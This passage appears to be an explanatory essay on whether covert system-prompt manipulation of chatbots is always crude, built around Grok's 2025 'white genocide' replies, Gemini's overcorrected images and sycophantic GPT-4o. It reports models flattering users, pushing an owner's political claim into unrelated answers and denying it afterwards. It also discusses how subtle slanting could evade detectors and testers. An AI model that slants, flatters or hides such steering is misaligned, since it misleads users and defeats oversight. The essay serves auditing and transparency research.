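# Whether system-prompt manipulation of language models is inherently crude and conspicuous

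## What a system prompt is, and what the question asks

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator of an AI chatbot places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and generate a continuation. The system prompt is the first text they take in. It gives the assistant a name and a tone, lists the tools it can use and describes what it should refuse. It applies to everyone who uses the product, so a person who can edit it can change what a very large number of people read.

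In May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary got replies about white farmers in South Africa, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Many people concluded that this kind of manipulation is easy to notice. The opposing view is that this particular edit was clumsy, and that careful instructions could have gone unnoticed.

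### How the instructions reach the model

The model retains nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that the software usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new message, and the system prompt in a separate field. When a user types a fifth question, the model processes the system prompt, then the four earlier questions and answers, then the new question. Changing the stored system prompt therefore changes all later replies without any retraining. Recent Claude models also accept a further system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the first.

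The separate field is mostly a convenience for programmers. Willison (2023), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI's software joins the labeled parts into one stream, with special markers between them. Nothing in that stream forces the model to obey the system prompt at the top, so companies train their models to give it priority. The training works well but not perfectly. Anthropic, for example, advises programmers whose system prompt asks for a one-letter answer to check in code that the model returned one letter.

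Someone who uses a system prompt to slant answers on a single subject puts the instruction in front of every conversation, including those about recipes and tax forms. The model has to work out from the wording when the instruction applies. The *scope* of an instruction is the set of questions its author means it to apply to. For example, the scope of "Give quantities in grams" might be cooking. A model that also converts the pounds in a user's short story about a boxer would then be applying the instruction outside its scope.

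Changing a model by training is slower than editing its system prompt and involves more people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers train the model on a broad set of ideal responses, then have it write its own, score those, and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Before release, the model goes through automated tests, hands-on checks by staff and a trial with a small number of users. The post also describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the behavior. On Monday it began putting the previous model back, which took about 24 hours even though that model already existed. Training changes billions of numbers that no one can read as text, while a prompt edit stays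 in a file in plain words. Someone who wants speed and few witnesses therefore has reason to prefer the prompt, although a colleague may open the file and see the change.

### Who can change it, and who can see it

More than one party writes a model's instructions. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked these instructions by source. System messages, which only OpenAI could supply, outranked messages from developers (the customers who build products on its models), which outranked messages from users. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls this layering a "prompt stack". *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recipe app: the model's maker asks for a helpful assistant, the app's owner asks for healthy dishes, and the user asks what to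 cook. Quite possibly none of them sees the full set of instructions. Some instructions can be hidden even from developers. Willison (2025) came across a hidden OpenAI prompt that apparently outranked developers' instructions, and asked the company to document it.

An *insider* is anyone inside the company, from engineer to owner, who can change the system prompt. Insiders differ widely in authority. xAI blamed the May 2025 incident on an unauthorized modification by someone who had bypassed its review process, and it had already blamed an employee for an unapproved edit that February. An owner who wanted to slant the model's answers might not have to bypass anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT, which makes sense only if the company thinks such use is possible.

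A company can change a system prompt several times in a week. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce changes to one of Grok's prompts from July 9, 12 and 15, 2025. Several of these changes concerned political incorrectness or whose opinions the answers should reflect. They add that companies rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts' effects, and appear to design and modify the prompts ad hoc.

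Users seldom see system prompts. Most companies keep them confidential, and some instruct the model to decline when a user asks for the text. They reasonably argue that a prompt can contain proprietary methods and that a user who has read the safety rules can get around them more easily. But secrecy also means that users can't tell an innocent prompt from a slanted one. Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people and found that 43.1% knew system prompts existed, 45% had only suspected it and 11.9% had no idea. The respondents rated their own knowledge of AI fairly high, and 44% used it at least daily, so the general public probably knows less.

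Some companies publish their system prompts, at least in part. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after the May incident. Anthropic's *System prompts* page includes one version of the core prompt for current Claude models, used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the other versions. The published prompts may omit a lot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five published Claude prompts with leaked copies. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and instructions about tools made up most of the difference. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaked copies are authentic, though four of the five contained at least three quarters of the official wording.

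### Crude, conspicuous, inherent

People who call prompt manipulation inherently crude and conspicuous are making several claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

A manipulation is *crude* if it changes answers its author meant to leave alone, or changes the intended ones in an absurd way. The manipulation that affected Grok's replies about baseball was crude in the first sense.

Whether a manipulation is *conspicuous* depends on who is in a position to notice it. A user in a single conversation has the least to go on, because they see one answer and can't compare it with an unedited model's. The public has more, because people post strange replies and others try the same question. CNBC reproduced Grok's replies this way. But this process depends on the replies looking strange, since hardly anyone shares an answer that looks sensible.

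A colleague who reads the prompt can find the instruction without first seeing an odd answer, but may still overlook it or misjudge its effect. Prompts can be long. The 155 chat-assistant prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, most of them leaked or reconstructed, averaged about 5,600 words, and a single sentence among those could change the model's behavior considerably. The wording of a prompt is also an imperfect guide to its effect. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), a paper on the standpoints that companies build into language models, notes that positions stated in a prompt do not always carry through to behavior.

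*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often a model's own values tilted its answers, first with no system prompt and then with several. An explicit instruction not to be biased had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7, but a long prompt of the kind Anthropic uses on claude.ai cut the bias by more than half. A reviewer who saw only the text of the prompts would probably have expected the explicit instruction to work better.

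The fourth observer is the outside tester, who cannot see the prompt or the model's internals but asks the model many questions and compares the answers. This works best when the tester has a baseline record of how the model answered before the suspected change. Statistical tests can then detect a shift too small for any single reader to notice.

Crudeness and conspicuousness often go together, but an edit can have one without the other. Suppose an insider adds a line about one local election, and the model applies it only to that election. The edit isn't crude, and a user might never suspect it, but any colleague who opened the prompt file would see it at once. A badly drafted instruction might produce nonsense only when someone writes in a language that few of the product's users speak. That edit is crude, but it might go unnoticed for a long time.

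The word *inherently* raises the question of whether the fault lies in the method or in the author. The Grok episode shows the method's limits if any instruction placed before every conversation is bound to affect unrelated answers, but it shows only what one person did on one night if a more careful author could have avoided that effect. The known cases can't settle this by themselves, because they include only manipulations that someone noticed.

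### Slant without falsehood

Manipulating a model can produce answers in which every sentence is true. These cases are harder to settle than those in which the model states something false, which a reader can check.

*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, without stating anything false. For example, two summaries of the same city budget can both be accurate, yet give residents who read only one of them different ideas of how the city is doing. One opens with the new library and longer bus hours, and mentions near the end that property tax will rise. The other opens with the tax rise and the city's debt, and mentions the library in its last line. Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, an article by computer scientists, raises this concern about schools, where a manipulated model could influence how pupils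 first encounter an idea.

*Sourcing bias* is a slant that comes from which sources a model consults, trusts or leaves out. If a user asks whether a new film is good, a chatbot that consults only newspaper critics may call it dull and overlong, while one that consults only audience ratings may call it a crowd-pleaser. Both can quote their sources accurately. A user who follows the links will find that they support the answer, but won't see the reviews the chatbot didn't consult.

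Every summary has to put something first, and a model that searches the web has to favor some pages over others. Operators give instructions about both choices for ordinary reasons, which is partly why it is hard to tell a slanted instruction from a sensible one.

### The positions

One view is that manipulation through the system prompt is inherently crude, because a standing instruction also affects unrelated conversations, where people notice it. The other is that the Grok edit failed because of how it was drafted, and that a careful instruction about framing or sources could shift answers without anyone noticing.

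A third position, between these two, is that a subtle edit can stay hidden from users and still be measurable. *Position is Power* gives it some early support. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of social groups, varying only whether the information about a group was in the system prompt or the user's message. In all six models, putting it in the system prompt produced more bias in how the model described people. It could also push the models' rankings of who should get a scarce resource further from their baseline. A user who saw one such answer would have had nothing to compare it with, but the researchers found the effect by comparing many answers under controlled conditions. They were not trying to conceal anything, so the experiment was an easier test than a determined insider would present. Still, they concluded that users can be unable to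 detect or correct biases of this kind, and argued that auditors should routinely examine system prompts.

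## The case that prompt manipulation gives itself away

The belief that prompt manipulation is easy to notice rests largely on the Grok incident of May 2025. The outline of that incident is clear because most of it happened in public, but xAI did not release the edited prompt, and parts of the argument depend on its contents.

### The incident

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI owns. People tag the account under a post, often to ask whether something is true, and Grok replies with a short public post (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

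"White genocide" is the claim that South Africa's white farmers are the victims of a campaign of racial killing. Police figures do not support it. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, point out that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive in most appears to be theft. Musk, who is from South Africa, had promoted the claim for months. On May 12, the United States took in a first group of white South Africans as refugees.

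The next day Musk shared a video of white crosses lining a road, each supposedly standing for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses stood for farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. Gizmodo guessed that Musk, or employees hoping to please him, had then intervened, but acknowledged it had no proof.

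xAI later put the edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) has users noticing the strange replies on Wednesday afternoon, which would be at least five and a half hours later.

One user asked Grok whether a figure for the pay of Toronto Blue Jays pitcher Max Scherzer was accurate, and the reply was entirely about South Africa. In other cases Grok answered the question and then changed the subject. It correctly counted the times HBO had changed its name, then added a paragraph about farm attacks. When another user asked it to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, Grok advised readers to drop their weapons and build a base with their squad, then discussed "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist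 at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok began its reply with white genocide.

Users' complaints did not stop Grok from bringing up South Africa. The Present Age, a newsletter, quotes a reply in which Grok apologized for straying from Scherzer's earnings and then immediately returned to the subject. The instruction was presumably still in the prompt, and a user's objection could not remove it.

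The replies stopped after several hours, and someone deleted many of them. By Thursday morning, Grok was answering CNBC with a denial that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. The company said nothing until late that day, nearly two days after the edit, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

The episode was unusually easy to spot because Grok repeated itself and replied in public. Golbeck told the Associated Press that chatbot answers normally vary, while Grok's kept making nearly identical points, which led her to conclude that someone had "hard-coded" them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler with first documenting the behavior. Because the replies were public, Toler could scroll through them on Grok's own page. If the same edit had been made to a chatbot that people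 use privately, nobody could have browsed all the replies.

### What xAI disclosed

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of the company's policies and values. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, in which someone is supposed to check an edit before it takes effect, and whoever made this one had circumvented it.

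The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The statement identified the cause, which outside experts had only guessed at. Some of them had thought that xAI might have retrained the model. But VentureBeat noted that the company had not said who made the change, what exactly it was, or how it got past review. The phrase "a specific response on a political topic" is also ambiguous, since it could describe an instruction about what to say when asked about South Africa or an instruction to bring up South Africa whatever the question.

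### The instruction Grok recited

The closest substitute for the missing prompt text came from Grok itself. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist, got the chatbot to recite what it presented as the change to its prompt. This version required Grok to accept the white genocide narrative as real and reflect that view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

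xAI never published the real text, and a model may invent such a text. There are still reasons to take the recitation seriously. A model can copy out its system prompt in a way that it could never copy out its training. Other users got similar accounts without going to much trouble. Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, quotes a reply to a question about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok volunteered that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real".

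But Grok also had access to what people were posting about it. When CNBC asked on Wednesday whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject, its answer cited X posts and news coverage of its behavior as evidence of a deliberate adjustment, so at least part of that account was secondhand. Agreement among several such accounts is weaker evidence if they could all have drawn on the same posts. Grok's denial on Thursday is no more reliable. If xAI had restored the old prompt by then, the prompt contained nothing unusual for Grok to report, and the denial was not evidence about Wednesday's prompt.

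If the words "even if the query is unrelated" are genuine, the model may simply have followed its instructions. Golbeck assumed instead that someone had made a mistake and that the response was coming up far more often than intended.

### A blunt tool

The argument that prompt manipulation is inherently crude starts from the fact that the model has to judge, in every conversation, whether an instruction applies. Even a model that judges well will sometimes get this wrong. If a popular chatbot gives a million answers a day that have nothing to do with the instruction, and misapplies it in one out of 10,000, it will produce 100 stray replies a day. One user posting a screenshot of such a reply is enough to start people investigating.

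Several commentators doubted that models judge well. Gizmodo called them "incredibly difficult to manipulate with precision". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point after a different Grok failure in July 2025. He said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", because they are still only predicting the next word. But a program that predicts words can still follow an instruction closely, and how closely it does so has to be measured. Hall was also talking about the models of mid-2025.

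Some experimental evidence supports this. The computer scientists Foulds, Feldman and Pan report in The Conversation that independent researchers produced similar off-topic answers by putting a short text in front of ordinary questions. As quoted, the text told the model always to regard the claim as true and to cite the song, but did not tell it to bring up South Africa in unrelated answers. If the report is right, a model can apply an instruction well beyond its subject without being told to. However, the article does not say how many questions the researchers tried or how often the effect appeared, and an instruction to "always" do something comes close to telling the model to apply it everywhere.

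The system prompts that companies use every day provide evidence to the contrary. Drew Breunig examined a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude and found many small patches that Anthropic had apparently added to fix problems after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, since its training data ended before the 2025 inauguration. That line, too, preceded every conversation. Platformer, which describes Breunig's findings, lists it as a benign example, which it presumably would not have done if Claude had been naming the president in unrelated conversations. A standing instruction on one subject can evidently have no visible effect most of the time, at least when it states an uncontroversial fact.

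Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave the best-known expert version of the argument. Guzdial said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that it is "not actually easy" to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. Even correcting a single falsehood, such as a model's repeated claim that people need to eat a stone a day, would take a lot of time and technical work. Someone in a hurry would have to use brute force, adding a block of text in front of whatever users typed. Guzdial thought this had happened with Grok, because a more careful change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would have affected only relevant questions.

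Guzdial was right about the prompt, as xAI confirmed a day later. His reasoning is less secure, because changes to the model itself can also affect unrelated answers. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whom 404 Media also interviewed, pointed out that a model trained on a batch of new answers may apply the pattern far too widely. He also recalled a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic found and amplified the part of Claude's internal workings that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, that version of Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic intended this effect, so the experiment doesn't show that careful changes to a model's internals must affect unrelated answers. But it does show that a chatbot can keep bringing up one subject without a manipulated prompt.

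### Habits that pull the other way

A model also keeps what it learned in training when someone edits its system prompt, and that training can work against the new instructions. Grok had learned from a vast amount of text in which courts, journalists and researchers reject the white genocide claim, and on the day before the edit it had corrected a post that promoted it.

Many of Wednesday's replies seem to reflect a conflict between the two. The answer about HBO added that courts and experts attribute farm attacks to general crime, and ended by describing Grok as "skeptical of both narratives". A reply about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson concluded that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. TechCentral quotes an answer that compared switching business software to swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks, then moved to South Africa and mentioned that courts and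 analysts deny the claim. These replies very poorly served anyone who wanted readers to believe in a white genocide. Some, like the one Thompson quotes, even told the user that there was an instruction.

Training is only one possible source of this resistance. Riedl noted that models can behave unpredictably when a hidden instruction contradicts other instructions, and Grok had other instructions. The prompt that xAI posted on GitHub that Thursday told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That instruction could easily produce a paragraph that doubts both sides. The edit may also have asked for some balance. Nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart without the text of the edit.

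The edit also seems to have shifted Grok's answers. On Tuesday Grok plainly corrected the story about the crosses. On Wednesday its answer described the genocide claim as "highly debated" and the truth as "complex". On Thursday its answer to Nolan and Smith described the same claim as "widely debunked" and unsupported by credible evidence. The questions differed, so this is a rough comparison. But a reader who first met the claim in the HBO answer would have thought it was an open question. If that reader had asked about South Africa, nothing in the answer would have looked out of place.

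### Why force and spread might go together

On this view, the two points together mean that an attempt to impose an opinion through a system prompt will either fail or be noticed. If the instruction is mild, the model's trained habits outweigh it, and the answers come out hedged or much as they were before. Whoever wrote the prompt then makes the wording stronger and more absolute. But wording strong enough to override what the model has learned about South Africa may also override what it has learned about staying on topic, so that it starts bringing up South Africa in answers to questions about baseball.

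Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argued that attempts like this one may work against Musk's interests. In his view, people may give a chatbot an almost mystical authority as long as they don't know how it works. Once they have seen an owner's politics in it, they can be as suspicious of it as they would be of any newspaper or cable channel. Platformer thought the replies were so irrelevant that the project was almost certain to backfire on the company.

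The dilemma assumes that the author of a prompt can adjust only how forceful it is, and the May incident can't test that assumption. If a prompt can be forceful about a subject and equally clear about where that subject ends, the dilemma no longer holds. The dilemma is also strongest for views that a model's training gives it strong grounds to reject. White genocide was close to the hardest case anyone could have picked, because it is a factual claim that the training data repeatedly contradicts. The training data gives a model much less basis for resisting an instruction about which of several true things to mention first.

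### Method or haste

The remaining premise is that quick edits are badly tested. Riedl said that if a prompt was the cause, xAI had deployed it without sufficient testing. Guzdial thought the change had gone out "quickly and haphazardly". Paul Graham, a technology investor, wrote that the outbursts resembled the bugs that appear after a recent patch. The circumstances fit, since somebody made this edit in the middle of the night in California and bypassed the one procedure designed to catch mistakes. A few dozen test questions about sports and television would very likely have exposed the problem.

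Testing of that kind takes little effort. The researchers who imitated the incident did it from outside the company, by placing text in front of questions and reading the answers. An insider could have done the same before changing the live prompt. Haste therefore explains why this edit was crude, but it doesn't show that prompt manipulation is inherently crude, because a more patient author would not make the same mistake.

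Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer that people who manipulate prompts tend to do it hastily, since they choose the method for its speed. Neumann and colleagues interpreted xAI's series of prompt changes that July as quick fixes, made when the model's behavior conflicted with the company's goals or its users' preferences, and Breunig's patches suggest that Anthropic also works this way at times. An employee acting without permission has another reason to hurry, because a colleague might ask questions if the preparation takes longer. But this is only a tendency in how people behave, and it fits a rogue employee at 3:15 in the morning much better than an owner, who can order a change and have the staff test it for a month.

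The two remaining premises, that a prompt reaches every conversation and that training works against it, are about the method itself. The May incident is weak evidence for them because any effects of the method were mixed with the effects of haste. A case without the haste would be more useful, and DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes a possible one. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. Google had apparently been trying to correct a real skew, in which a request for pictures of lawyers returned only men. The correction also affected images of historical figures, even when users specifically asked for a male pope.

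The change to Gemini was a company's deliberate policy, and nobody has suggested that a lone employee slipped it in overnight. It still affected requests for which it made no sense, which supports the idea that steering a model tends to overshoot. The support is limited because DiResta infers only that something between the request and the picture was overriding users' wishes, and that need not have been a system prompt. This kind of error is also easier to see in pictures than in text.

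Musk said of Gemini at the time, in a comment DiResta quotes, that he was glad Google had "overplayed their hand" because this had made its programming clear to everyone. His remark presupposes that Google could have done the same thing less conspicuously.

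## The case that the fault lay in the drafting

If Google could have steered its image generator less conspicuously, whoever edited Grok's prompt could have been more careful too. Several commentators reached that conclusion in 2025. In *The Grok 'White Genocide' Incident*, Molloy (2025) wrote that people were "just lucky" the attempt was so ham-fisted. On this view, a competent author would have slanted Grok's answers too subtly to attract attention.

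### What the instructions apparently said

Both of the best-known failures seem to involve instructions with no limit on their scope. The text that Grok recited as the May edit, which the model may have invented, applied "even if the query is unrelated". AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by a group of AI forecasters, quotes more of the text, including instructions to acknowledge the complexity of the issue and to stay skeptical of mainstream accounts that dismiss the claim. If the text is genuine, Grok's hedged replies that Wednesday followed the instructions fairly closely, so they are weaker evidence that its training was working against the edit.

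The same essay traces Gemini's historical pictures to an instruction in its prompt to show a range of genders and ethnicities "for each depiction including people". The instruction made no exception for history, apparently because its writer had not thought of cases like Vikings, so Gemini was following it as written when it drew Black and brown ones.

A theory that UnHerd picked up online in May 2025 puts more of the blame on the model. According to the theory, a developer noticed more questions about white genocide and told Grok to present the topic as controversial without dismissing it, but Grok took the instruction too literally and applied it too often. Better drafting might not have prevented this kind of overgeneralization, in which a model applies an instruction outside its intended scope. The theory is speculation, but nobody can rule it out without seeing the actual instruction.

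### Who expects a less visible version

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, asked readers to assume that later interventions would be "more subtle, relevant, and personalized". If a slant appears only in relevant answers, someone asking about baseball won't see it. If it is also personalized, two users who compare answers can't easily tell it from ordinary tailoring.

Newton assumes this without trying to prove it, though the column does show how often companies change their products without telling users. In May 2025, Google replaced a version of its Gemini model with one that was better at writing code, and some early testers found it worse at other tasks. Researchers were already questioning the industry's habit of withdrawing old models without notice. Once a model is gone, nobody can compare its answers with a new model's unless someone saved them. But people did notice one of the silent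 changes Newton lists, the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

In an essay comparing Grok with Gemini, Renée DiResta points out that xAI's chatbot was doing what Musk had accused Google's of doing. DiResta concludes more broadly that every such system embodies choices about what to emphasize and whose perspective to center. In both cases, absurd results made those choices visible. DiResta adds that scholars of propaganda study how repetition and framing build people's sense of reality, and neither requires an odd or false sentence. The comparison shows that people with opposite politics can have the same fear, but not that either company would have succeeded with a better instruction, because neither is known to have tried one.

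The essayist Brian Phillips made the argument most fully in The Ringer's *Elon Musk’s Grok Has Lost Its Non-Sentient Mind* (2025), published that July after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. He asks what would have happened if someone had made the chatbot 3 percent antisemitic instead of 100 percent. He thinks that each post would have had very little effect, but that millions of people reading slightly biased answers could gradually come to see the world differently. In his view, nobody will be able to see this happening once the technology is "properly tuned".

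This assumes that a prompt can weaken bias evenly across all answers. "3 percent" could mean that every answer leans very slightly, which a reader would probably miss. It could also mean that three answers in a hundred are blatantly biased and the rest are normal, in which case a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would produce 30,000 blatant ones. Phillips's argument depends on the first meaning, and experiments are needed to show whether a prompt can achieve it.

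Practice might help a prompt's author learn to be discreet. Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, presumes that Musk had kept trying to bend Grok to his will since that February. He predicts that powerful people will use language models to shape others' ideas "sooner or later", but doesn't say that they will do it well. Grok's July posts were far more extreme than those in the May incident, so if anyone at xAI was learning to be discreet, they had not yet succeeded.

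The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee doubted that skill would be enough. In a column that TechCentral republished, he called both Google's and xAI's changes clumsy, but thought Google could fix its problem with better and more diverse data. Keeping Grok in line with one political movement, he argued, would mean working against credible sources indefinitely and readjusting the model whenever the movement changed its mind. Lee also described an answer in which Grok said it was skeptical that six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust. He blamed the published instruction not to defer to mainstream media, while xAI blamed a programming error. The answer was on topic and still caused a scandal, so staying on topic doesn't hide a slant if the content is outrageous.

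AI Futures Project worries about subtler prompt manipulation too, but its forecasters doubt that a patient manipulator would choose the prompt. A quick edit suits an impulsive executive, but a company with a long-term plan could build the slant in through training, where it would be subtler and where publishing the prompt would not expose it. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* supports part of this argument, reporting that people can already train a hidden loyalty into a model that outside testing fails to detect. If careful manipulators prefer training, prompt edits will mostly be crude because of who makes them, even if the method allows subtler ones. But many insiders who can't order a training run can edit a prompt, and some of them may be careful.

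### The argument from selection

None of these writers tested a careful edit. Their best argument is that nobody knows of every prompt edit insiders have made to slant answers, only the ones that were discovered, and crude edits are much easier to discover.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders have made 20 manipulative edits to system prompts. Ten were crude, with a 90% chance each of being found, and ten were subtle, with a 5% chance each. On average, the public would know of nine crude edits and 0.5 subtle ones. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that prompt manipulation is almost always crude, even though half of the edits were subtle.

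The list would probably look the same if the ten subtle edits had never existed, because the chance that all ten escape notice is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The absence of known subtle edits is therefore only weak evidence against them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there were ten subtle edits or none should lower the probability of ten from 50% to about 37% on learning that none has come to light.

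The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these further invented cases show.

| Subtle edits made | Chance of finding each | Subtle edits found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% |

If there were 100 subtle edits and each had a 5% chance of being found, people would almost certainly know of at least one. Defenders of the argument can avoid this conclusion by assuming a 1% chance instead. But if they can lower the figure whenever no edits are found, the lack of discoveries can never count against their argument. They need an independent reason to think subtle edits are hard to find.

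In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied ten kinds of covert influence in chatbot answers, including political slant and undisclosed product promotion. They had two small models produce examples with overt influence, to give detectors the best possible chance. Classifiers trained on some of these examples often missed the same kind of influence in a new context, and they also flagged harmless answers with similar vocabulary. Using other language models as judges did not solve the problem, even when the judges were larger or better at reasoning.

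Detection is difficult partly because slanted answers may be rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is slanted, and a detector catches 90% of slanted answers but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million answers, it will catch 90 of the 100 slanted ones and flag about 10,000 ordinary ones. More than 99% of its alarms will be false, and whoever checks them may soon stop.

Even when someone notices a slant, they may not trace it to an edit. Srivastav and colleagues note that training can produce the same behaviors without anyone intending it, and they found at least one example of each kind of behavior in every publicly available model they tested for it. A tester who noticed a slight political lean caused by an edit would probably attribute it to the training data, so the edit would not be added to the list of known manipulations.

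### Replies to the argument

The lack of known subtle edits therefore proves little. But the same reasoning could be used to defend a belief in anything well hidden, so it gives no reason to believe that subtle edits exist.

The argument also accounts only for discovery by reading answers. But a subtle edit is still text that somebody wrote, and colleagues may have seen it. Employees change jobs, fall out with their employers and talk to reporters, and prompts leak. If each subtle edit had a 5% chance of becoming public each year, about 40% of them would be public after ten years. AI Futures Project wants legal protections for whistleblowers, such as those Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed, partly so that employees will report secret instructions.

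Not all the known cases are crude. According to Fortune (2025), the unapproved edit of February 2025 made Grok ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and the reported effects were confined to that subject. The paper on secret loyalties mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though a prompt may not have caused this. These cases suggest that a manipulation can stay on its subject and that people can still find it.

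### The record that would decide it

DiResta asked companies to publish their current and earlier system prompts, provide audit trails for their models' outputs, and disclose whenever they adjust a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive. These measures were meant to give the public grounds for trust. The records would also supply a count of the edits that nobody noticed, which the selection argument lacks.

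Researchers could compare the model's saved answers from before and after every edit meant to influence opinion. If nearly all of these edits had affected unrelated answers or done nothing, the method would look inherently crude. If many had shifted answers on their subject for months without a complaint, the May edit would look like one author's bad work.

The record would have to be complete. Some people suggested that the May text had reached Grok through a peripheral tool, so a log of the main prompt would have missed it. The record would also need to give the reasons for each edit, because an instruction to prefer official statistics could be a sensible rule or a way to protect a government. Someone other than the people under suspicion would have to control it. DiResta worried that xAI's publication of its prompts could be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed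 Musk. Even if xAI keeps publishing its prompts, they only show changes in the wording, not in Grok's answers.

Experiments can partly replace this record. Researchers can write slanted instructions themselves and report every result, including those no user would have noticed.

### Too slight for readers, large enough to measure

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, accept part of each side's case. They cite decades of research on framing to agree that a change in framing can affect people's judgment even when it is too slight for them to recognize. But they think a systematic comparison can detect such a change.

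A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so a reader who gets two different replies to the same question can't tell whether anyone has changed the prompt. Nobody can read enough answers on enough subjects to monitor a chatbot by hand, either. A program that compares many answers with a baseline avoids both problems. When Kröger and Barkett tested such a program on prompts they had biased themselves, it caught nearly all of them.

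If they are right, the chance of finding a subtle edit depends on how hard people look. The invented 5% would apply if nobody ran such comparisons, and it could be much higher if someone did. The main obstacle to detection is manipulation that is "personalized", Newton's third adjective. Srivastav and colleagues warn that covert influence may appear only with certain phrasings or for certain kinds of user, so an outside tester with a new account and a fixed list of questions could miss it. The comparison also detects any kind of change, so someone still has to work out whether the change was a slant.

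Kröger and Barkett call it an open question whether anyone can reliably guide a model toward a coherent ideology, and they don't claim that subtle steering works.

### Where the sides part

Phillips writes as if a chatbot has no choice but to obey its hidden instructions. Tufekci, in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, calls system prompts mere guidelines and argues that models can be nudged but not controlled. If Tufekci is right, forcing an opinion on a model will often go wrong. But a nudge may be all that a careful manipulator wants, as long as it keeps pushing in the same direction. The disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can test:

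- When an author states clearly which subject an instruction covers, does the model keep to it?
- Can a prompt move answers by a small, steady amount, or does it have no effect on most of them and a glaring effect on a few?
- Is it easier to slant answers by telling a model which sources to trust than by telling it what to conclude?
- Do users notice a slant when every answer is relevant and plausible?
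- Can colleagues who read the prompt, or outside testers who compare answers, find what users miss, and is anyone actually checking?

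## Can a model keep an instruction to its subject?

A standing instruction about South Africa stays in the model's context even when a user asks about a pitcher's salary, so the model has to work out that the instruction doesn't apply. Published tests suggest that models do this well when the instruction names a simple condition, but much less well when they have to infer from the situation where it applies.

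### How the prompt gets into unrelated answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and any of the text so far can affect those probabilities, even if it is irrelevant to the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports experiments on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models in which tokens from earlier in the prompt became more probable in the answer, even when the researchers had picked them at random. False statements had an especially large effect.

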